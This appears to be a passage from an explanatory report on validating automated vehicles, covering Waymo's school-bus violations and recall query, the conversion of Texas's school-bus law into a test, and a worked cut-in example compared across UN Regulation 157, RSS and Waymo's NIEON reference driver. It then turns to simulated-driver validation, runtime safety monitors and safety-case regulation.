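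The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route and a 25 March incident reported in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also examine what caused those later incidents. It has not concluded that the fix failed.

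Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public, but the districts' figures give a rough idea of its size. If NHTSA counted all 25 violations recorded before the fix was complete, "most" means it knows of at least 26 afterwards. The two districts had reported about eight by the end of January, so the rest would have to come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

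Finding a majority of the violations after the fix doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. The later period may be longer, the cars may have met more buses, and people were now looking for violations. To calculate a rate, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses, a number it requested in December 2025.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. All 519 of Austin's buses have cameras, but in a city without them, a car could pass a bus and leave no record with the police.

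### Turning the Texas rule into a test

Section 545.066 of the Texas transportation code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that is operating its visual signal. They may proceed when the bus starts moving again, the bus driver signals them to go, or the visual signal is off.

A first draft of a test could put a bus in the right lane of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, while the car approaches at the speed limit. The car passes if

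- its speed reaches zero before it reaches the bus, and
- its speed stays at zero until one of the three legal conditions for going on is met.

The second condition is essential because a test that ended when the car stopped would often have passed the faulty software. Hafezizadeh complained that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign. The test also has to last long enough, since a run that ended after 30 seconds could have missed the violation on 1 December.

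The draft still doesn't define an active signal. In *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018), the Texas state police (DPS) read the law as counting either flashing red lights or a stop sign, so the test needs buses that show only one of them. NHTSA used a broader category that included passing a bus that is preparing to load, for example while the stop arm starts to swing out. Passing at that moment could count as an incident for NHTSA without clearly breaking the Texas rule.

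The law gives no distance from which a driver must recognise the signal, but a tester can calculate one. At 35 mph, the limit on East Oltorf Street, a car covers 15.6 metres per second. Braking to a stop at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes about 41 metres, and one second to recognise the lights adds 16, for a total of about 57 metres. If the lights come on when the car is only 15 metres away, even hard braking can't stop it in time, so failing the car for not stopping would be a false rejection, and the tester has to decide what the car should do instead.

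The phrase "from either direction" describes a car on the same road as the bus, but the Atlanta car came from the side, where Waymo said the signals were out of view. A stricter requirement could make the car wait for any stopped school bus whose signals it cannot see. This would protect children getting off, but it would also delay the car beside parked buses.

Texas doesn't require drivers to stop for a school bus on a separate roadway. According to FindLaw's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, roadways are separate only if they are divided by a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles or a clearly marked section built to impede traffic, and a left-turn lane alone doesn't count. East Oltorf Street had only a left-turn lane, so the Waymo car had to stop. State laws differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians, so the correct response on the same layout may change when the car moves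 to another state. Drivers on an undivided two-lane road get no exemption in Georgia, as elsewhere, but a test plan for Atlanta needs Georgia's rule for wider roads rather than Texas's.

The conditions for moving again are no easier to check. Flashing lamps are dark for part of every cycle, so a single camera image can't show that the signal is off. The test could require the lamps to stay dark for two seconds, but that number isn't in the law. If a lorry blocks the car's view of the lamps, the car must not treat them as off. The car also has to tell whether the bus driver is waving to it or to a child, and whether a bus that rolls forward half a metre has moved off.

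Combining seven makes of bus, four directions of approach, three signal states, five road layouts, and day and night gives 840 cases. At five minutes each, two cars would need 35 hours to run every case once. They could have completed 96 runs in the four hours at the Austin car park. By the 3/n rule, 96 independent runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

### A mark for calling the fix a success

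Waymo deployed the fix after what it called "successful validation", but its recall report doesn't give the test conditions or the result that counted as success. In December 2025, the company said the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. A crash rate doesn't measure whether a car stops for a school bus, and the school bus incidents involved no collisions.

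The comparison with human drivers could serve as a standard if someone stated the rates. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 970 in five weeks of a 36-week school year. Waymo's cars made five illegal passes in roughly five school weeks after the fix. Waymo's claim therefore holds for Austin in that period only if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped school buses. As with stop signs, the average driver is a lenient standard, and Waymo uses a fully attentive driver as the standard when it judges some collisions.

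The requirement was clear enough before the first incident. But the public record contains neither a list of the conditions in which Waymo had to test it nor a criterion, set in advance, for judging whether the fix had worked. Waymo may have had both internally, but outsiders can't check them.

Such a mark could allow fewer than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, including passes caused by remote workers' mistakes, with results reported separately for each kind of road and approach. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that they meet the mark overall, which would take 15 weeks at 2,000 encounters a week. If Waymo had published this mark on 17 November 2025 and started counting that day, the violation on 1 December would have ended the first attempt after two weeks.

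## Motorway cut-ins: three written pass marks compared

Waymo published no pass mark for its school bus fix, but regulators and companies have published several for motorway cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. None depends on how the driving system was trained. They are all formulas or simulation models, so we can apply them to one event and compare the results.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car from the next lane cuts in 12 metres ahead of it at 20 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second, so the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 1.2 seconds.

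Some of the marks also depend on how the other car moves sideways. In this example, both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and each starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre-wide lane. The other car moves sideways at a steady 1 metre per second, and the gap is 12 metres when its nearest front wheel is 0.3 metres inside the automated car's lane.

### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

The first pass mark comes from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive on motorways without supervision but with a driver ready to take over on request. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The text in force since 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the system can also change lanes by itself to reach a safe stop, so it covers this event. The figures here are from the 2023 text, although the Council of the EU lists further proposals to amend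 the regulation in June 2026.

The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. Here the right-hand side is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds. The time to collision is 1.2 seconds, so the automated car must avoid the collision. The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the wheel reaches the 0.3-metre line. In the example it has been visible for 1.15 seconds.

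The formula is a braking calculation. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the 0.35 seconds allowed for perceiving the danger and building up braking force. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then removes the closing speed over another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.33 metres. The car needs 11.83 metres and has 12, so it avoids the collision by 17 centimetres. At a closing speed of 10.1 metres per second, the rule would no longer require it to avoid the collision.

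The regulation also forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, an annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance. If a competent and careful driver could have avoided the collision, the system should avoid it too. The first simulated driver works as follows:

- The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane without causing concern.
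- Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.59 metres per second squared.
- The driver brakes like this only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

In the example, this driver starts to brake 0.375 seconds after the wheel reaches the 0.3-metre line. By then the gap is 8.25 metres, but braking takes 9.47 metres. The driver hits the other car at a closing speed of 4.3 metres per second, so by this model the collision was unpreventable.

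The result depends heavily on how fast the other car moves sideways:

| Sideways speed | Rule on time to collision | First simulated driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | Must avoid | Avoids |
| 1 m/s | Must avoid | Hits at 4.3 m/s |
| 1.8 m/s | No requirement, because the movement was visible for only 0.64 s | Hits at 8.4 m/s |

The second row isn't a contradiction, because under the regulation automated systems should prevent some collisions that a person could not. But two testers who both report a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second may have run tests of very different difficulty. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four reference drivers to show that the choice of numbers to describe a cut-in affects some systems under test more than others.

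The second simulated driver predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross, and brakes gently at first. It comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), by Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission. In the example, it identifies a risk as soon as the other car starts to move over, and starts braking 0.75 seconds later, with 16 metres left. Braking at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared takes only about 14 metres, so it avoids the collision. The regulation's two careful-driver models therefore give different results on whether this collision was preventable.

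### Mobileye's safe distance

The formula for safe distances in Mobileye's driving systems is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a set of minimal requirements that every self-driving car should satisfy. For one car behind another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

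or zero if the result is negative. Mattas and colleagues used these parameter values when they simulated it:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the car behind | 30 m/s in this example |
| v₂ | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s in this example |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.75 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the car behind before it responds | 3 m/s² |
| b₁ | Least braking it then applies | 6 m/s² |
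| b₂ | Hardest braking of the car in front | 6 m/s² |

The four terms come to 22.5 + 0.8 + 86.7 − 33.3 = 76.7 metres, more than six times the actual gap. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can until it stops, while the car behind accelerates for 0.75 seconds before it brakes. The UN rule requires only 11.8 metres because it assumes the front car keeps its speed.

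The result also depends on the chosen values. With a response time of 0.35 seconds, the minimum falls to 58 metres. If the front car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum would rise to 85 metres. Standard 2846 (2022) from the engineering society IEEE lists the assumptions about other road users that such safety models have to make, including how hard a car in front may brake, but leaves others to choose the values.

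A short gap alone doesn't make the situation dangerous, since cars in neighbouring lanes often drive side by side. RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and the car must react only when both distances are too short. With Mattas and colleagues' values, two cars driving straight need about 1.4 metres between them. If one moves towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need about 3.4 metres. The cars in the example start 1.7 metres apart, so the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the other car begins to move over.

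RSS then assigns the automated car a "proper response". Because the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, the car must first stop any sideways movement towards the other car. If that is not enough, it must brake at 6 metres per second squared or more within 0.75 seconds. In the example, it starts braking with 16 metres left and avoids the collision if the other car keeps its speed.

But suppose the other driver brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared from the moment the gap is 12 metres. That car stops after 33 metres, so the automated car has 45 metres in which to stop. From 30 metres per second it needs 75 metres, even if it starts braking at the same moment. The automated car therefore crashes despite giving the proper response, but it still passes under RSS because the other driver created the unsafe gap.

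RSS guarantees safety only under certain conditions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars in traffic followed them. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo writes that following the rules should guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that no collision happens. The theorem holds only if its assumptions do, and a driver who cuts in 12 metres ahead has broken one of them.

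Mattas and colleagues also found cases in which RSS's proper response caused a crash. They simulated thousands of cut-ins with different speeds and gaps, using RSS as a simulated driver to see which collisions it avoided. In most of the results, RSS did better than the UN rule and the first careful driver. When a car far ahead moved over slowly, RSS braked early and avoided collisions that those two did not. But when a much slower car was close and drifted over slowly, RSS made the automated car brake, which kept it in the other car's way. Without braking, the automated car would have been past the other car before their paths crossed.

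### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo judges its software against a simulated human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is a stricter standard than the average driver. An earlier company paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes a reference driver whose response time, steering and braking come from recordings of people in real traffic.

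*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests of urgent situations that another road user starts, such as a cut-in. Waymo takes these situations from human crash data, its own test driving and experts' knowledge of the roads, and recreates them in simulation. It runs its software and NIEON through the same situations and compares them on collisions and on collisions that cause injury.

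NIEON has no fixed response time. Its response takes longer if the danger becomes apparent gradually, according to a straight-line formula:

response time = c + k × (time over which the danger becomes apparent)

Waymo fitted the formula to human data and can make the test stricter by lowering c, which resembles choosing a faster percentile of the human population. Waymo says it bases its choice of c on the minimum level of risk it considers acceptable.

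In the cut-in, that choice can decide whether NIEON crashes. A driver who brakes as hard as the UN's first model has to start within 1.4 seconds of the other car starting to move over to avoid the collision. Suppose the danger becomes apparent over the 0.85 seconds that the car takes to reach the lane marking, and k is 0.6 (both invented for illustration). If c is 0.5 seconds, NIEON responds after 1.0 seconds and avoids the collision, but if c is 1.0, it responds after 1.5 seconds and crashes.

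In 2022, Waymo also reported results for a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its simulated car replacing the driver who had to react. The NIEON reference driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. Waymo built the software, the reference driver and the simulation, so the comparison needs independent checking.

### Why the verdicts differ

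| Mark | Main assumptions | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| UN rule | Response and brake build-up take 0.35 s; the other car keeps its speed | The car must avoid the collision |
| UN's first simulated driver | Braking starts 1.15 s after the other car leaves the middle of its lane | Unpreventable |
| UN's second simulated driver | Braking starts 0.75 s after the paths look likely to cross | Preventable |
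| RSS | The other car may brake to a stop at any moment | The gap is unsafe; the car must brake, but may pass even if it crashes |
| NIEON | An attentive person, with a response time that Waymo can adjust | Depends on the response time |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of numbers. The longest and shortest response delays in the table differ by 0.8 seconds, and in that time the 12-metre gap shrinks by 8 metres. The marks also start timing the response at different moments. The UN rule starts when the other car's wheel is inside the lane, whereas RSS can require a response when that car has barely begun to move across.

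The remaining differences between the pass marks come from different ideas of what a pass should mean. The UN rule is based on what a machine with good brakes can do, and the simulated drivers on what a person could do. RSS is based on who created the danger. Waymo's tests compare results over many situations, so its software could crash in this cut-in and still pass by doing better than NIEON in others.

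Engineers can settle the first kind of disagreement by measuring how brakes and drivers perform, but the second depends on what the public is entitled to expect from an automated car, which measurement cannot settle.

### Are the simulated drivers like real ones?

A simulated driver used as a pass mark for careful driving should at least avoid the crashes that real careful drivers avoid. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) checked whether the UN's two simulated drivers do.

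The researchers used data from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving on public roads. They and an earlier project selected 38 near-crashes from 685 cut-in conflicts. Each had clear enough video and an undistracted driver who braked rather than steered. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and removed the real driver's reaction by holding that driver's car at a constant speed from the moment it had begun to slow. Then they put each simulated driver in control. When no driver reacted, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

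| Compared with the real driver | First simulated driver | Second simulated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but did not crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and did not crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first simulated driver crashed in three events that real people had survived, and in each the other car moved sideways quickly. This simulated driver waits for the other car to leave the middle of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to respond, however sudden the movement is. Real drivers react faster when a situation is more urgent. The fixed delay also explains the difference between the first two rows of the table of sideways speeds above.

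The second simulated driver never crashed, but it often braked before a person would have reacted. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. This can make the pass mark too strict. If the simulated driver slows down for a harmless wobble and the other car swerves into the lane two seconds later, the simulated driver already has more room. Under the annex, the collision would then count as preventable, although a careful person might have had no chance to avoid it.

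Three crashes in the 24 events that needed a reaction is 12.5%, but with so small a sample, the true rate for such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The sample also included only near-crashes, so the real drivers were certain to have a perfect record. Excluding crashes probably made little difference, since only three of the original 685 conflicts were crashes, and those 685 included distracted drivers. Olleja and colleagues want future studies to include crashes, which would show what careful people cannot avoid.

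Mattas and colleagues had tested their model only on drone recordings of ordinary driving on German motorways, which contain no crashes. The recordings show drivers starting to slow gently a few seconds before another car crosses the line, which supports the idea that a careful driver anticipates. Olleja and colleagues agree that anticipation matters, but object to how little it takes to trigger it.

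Newer models are meant to reproduce more of this behaviour. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares one such model with human data in three kinds of scenario. The researchers adjusted its parameters by hand to match the data in the first two, so the close fit there is weaker evidence of how it would perform in new situations. They used the same values for both, though, which makes a close fit harder to achieve than adjusting the values for each separately.

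### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, Waymo used a simulated human to defend its car after a collision. On 23 January, the car hit a child who had stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV during the morning drop-off at a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA that the injuries were minor, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

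Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child. It says Waymo's "peer-reviewed model" estimates that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The description fits NIEON. Waymo developed the model, applied it to its own collision and announced the result without giving the response time or braking it assumed. Peer review of the model doesn't check how Waymo applied it to this collision.

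A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on response time. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car takes 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human takes 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore started braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A human who responded that much sooner would have done as well as the car, while one who responded 0.15 seconds later than Waymo's modelled human would not have braked before the impact.

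The speed before the child appeared also matters. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that its modelled human also approached at 17 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the SUV was double-parked and cautions that the comparison is "not that simple". A careful driver might have passed the SUV at 10 mph on a school morning. With the same response time and brakes, that driver would have stopped before reaching the child.

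*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risk in good time and "competent" as driving well once the situation is critical. A comparison that begins when the child appears measures only competence. According to the survey, a driver who is too careful holds up traffic, so the reference driver can't slow down at every parked car.

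### A separate monitor

Besides serving as pass marks for tests, formulas of this kind could run in the car as it drives, as Koopman and Wagner suggest in their 2016 paper on testing self-driving cars. Their design has two parts. One plans the route and drives, and may contain trained components. The other is a monitor, written as conventional software, that checks each command against a safety envelope. If a command would take the car outside the envelope, the monitor overrides it and moves the car to a safe state.

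The safety requirements then apply mainly to the monitor. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement this way, so the monitor has to meet the strict grade and the planner a lower one. Engineers have to prove that the monitor catches the planner's dangerous decisions, but not that the planner always makes good ones. The car also needs a dependable fallback, since switching off the planner at 108 km/h would otherwise leave nothing controlling the car.

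In the cut-in, a monitor based on RSS would compare the 12-metre gap with the 77-metre minimum and brake the car, regardless of the planner's output. The monitor needs only a few numbers, such as the two cars' speeds and the distances between them. Testers can write down the correct output for any combination of these numbers, and an engineer can read the code. The envelope can also serve as the pass mark in tests that nobody can repeat exactly.

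The main objection is that the monitor relies on the car's perception to measure the gap. If a trained detector misses the car that cuts in, the nearest vehicle it reports may be 150 metres away. The monitor then correctly calculates that the gap is more than 77 metres and does nothing. The same happens if the detector places the other car in the wrong lane. In Tempe, a monitor that relied on the Uber software's prediction of where the woman would go would have approved the car's path.

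Smaller errors matter too. At these speeds, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 metre per second reduces the RSS minimum distance by more than 3 metres. Under the UN rule, an error a tenth as large would change the pass-fail result.

Engineers can reduce the problem by giving the monitor its own sensors and a simpler task. It only has to find an obstacle, not recognise a car, and Salay and Czarnecki think engineers can specify that task completely for radar and lidar. Suppose the planner's perception and the monitor's each miss one cut-in in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail in one cut-in in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both fail in about one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Separating the monitor makes its requirements easy to verify, but the team still has to show how often the two perception systems fail together.

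### Fixed tests and safety cases

A regulator that relies on formulas needs one for every hazard. According to Mattas and colleagues, a regulator can either set an overall target, such as a maximum number of deaths, or list the situations in which the car must avoid a collision. An overall target expresses what the public wants, but a manufacturer would find it very hard to prove it has met one. Manufacturers can design for a list and authorities can check it, but nobody can tell from it how many accidents the cars will have. Manufacturers may also fit their designs to the listed tests, so regulators have discussed letting authorities choose any scenario.

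Regulation 157 combines fixed requirements with an audit. The system must meet the rule for cut-ins and pass track and road tests. The manufacturer must also document why the system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as posing no more risk than a competently and carefully driven ordinary vehicle. The authority then assesses the argument through targeted spot checks and tests.

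This works for motorways, where a few kinds of event cause most of the danger. For cars that drive everywhere, rule-makers have moved further towards the safety case, the structured argument that SMIRK's developers also used. The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can turn into national law. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force about a month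 later.

The technical regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the proposal, requires four things:

- a management system for safety within the company
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use

Under the UN rules, self-driving cars must do at least as well as a competent human driver. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft a UN working party approved in January did not prescribe a single numerical mark for this. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

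Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but that standard still needs a method of measurement. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulated tests concentrate too much on avoiding collisions. It proposes judging driving behaviour more broadly, in each scenario and overall, with the same framework before and after a car goes on the road. A broader evaluation could have marked a car down for a high approach speed outside a school even if no child had appeared.

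UL's standard 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman leading the work, also centres on a safety case. It lists the subjects the safety case has to address, including machine learning and the hazards of the intended roads. It sets no minimum performance for a cut-in, so the developer has to set one and defend it to an assessor.

A safety case can deal with hazards for which nobody has a formula, and it requires the developer to explain its choices, but it also gives the developer more freedom in making them. A manufacturer could judge the cut-in by the UN's first simulated driver, who crashes, or by the second, who doesn't. An assessor can object to the more lenient choice, but needs to know whether the manufacturer made it before or after seeing its car's results. Outsiders could spot the loosened limit in SMIRK's test report because the developers had also published the written requirement,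 which makers of commercial cars seldom do.
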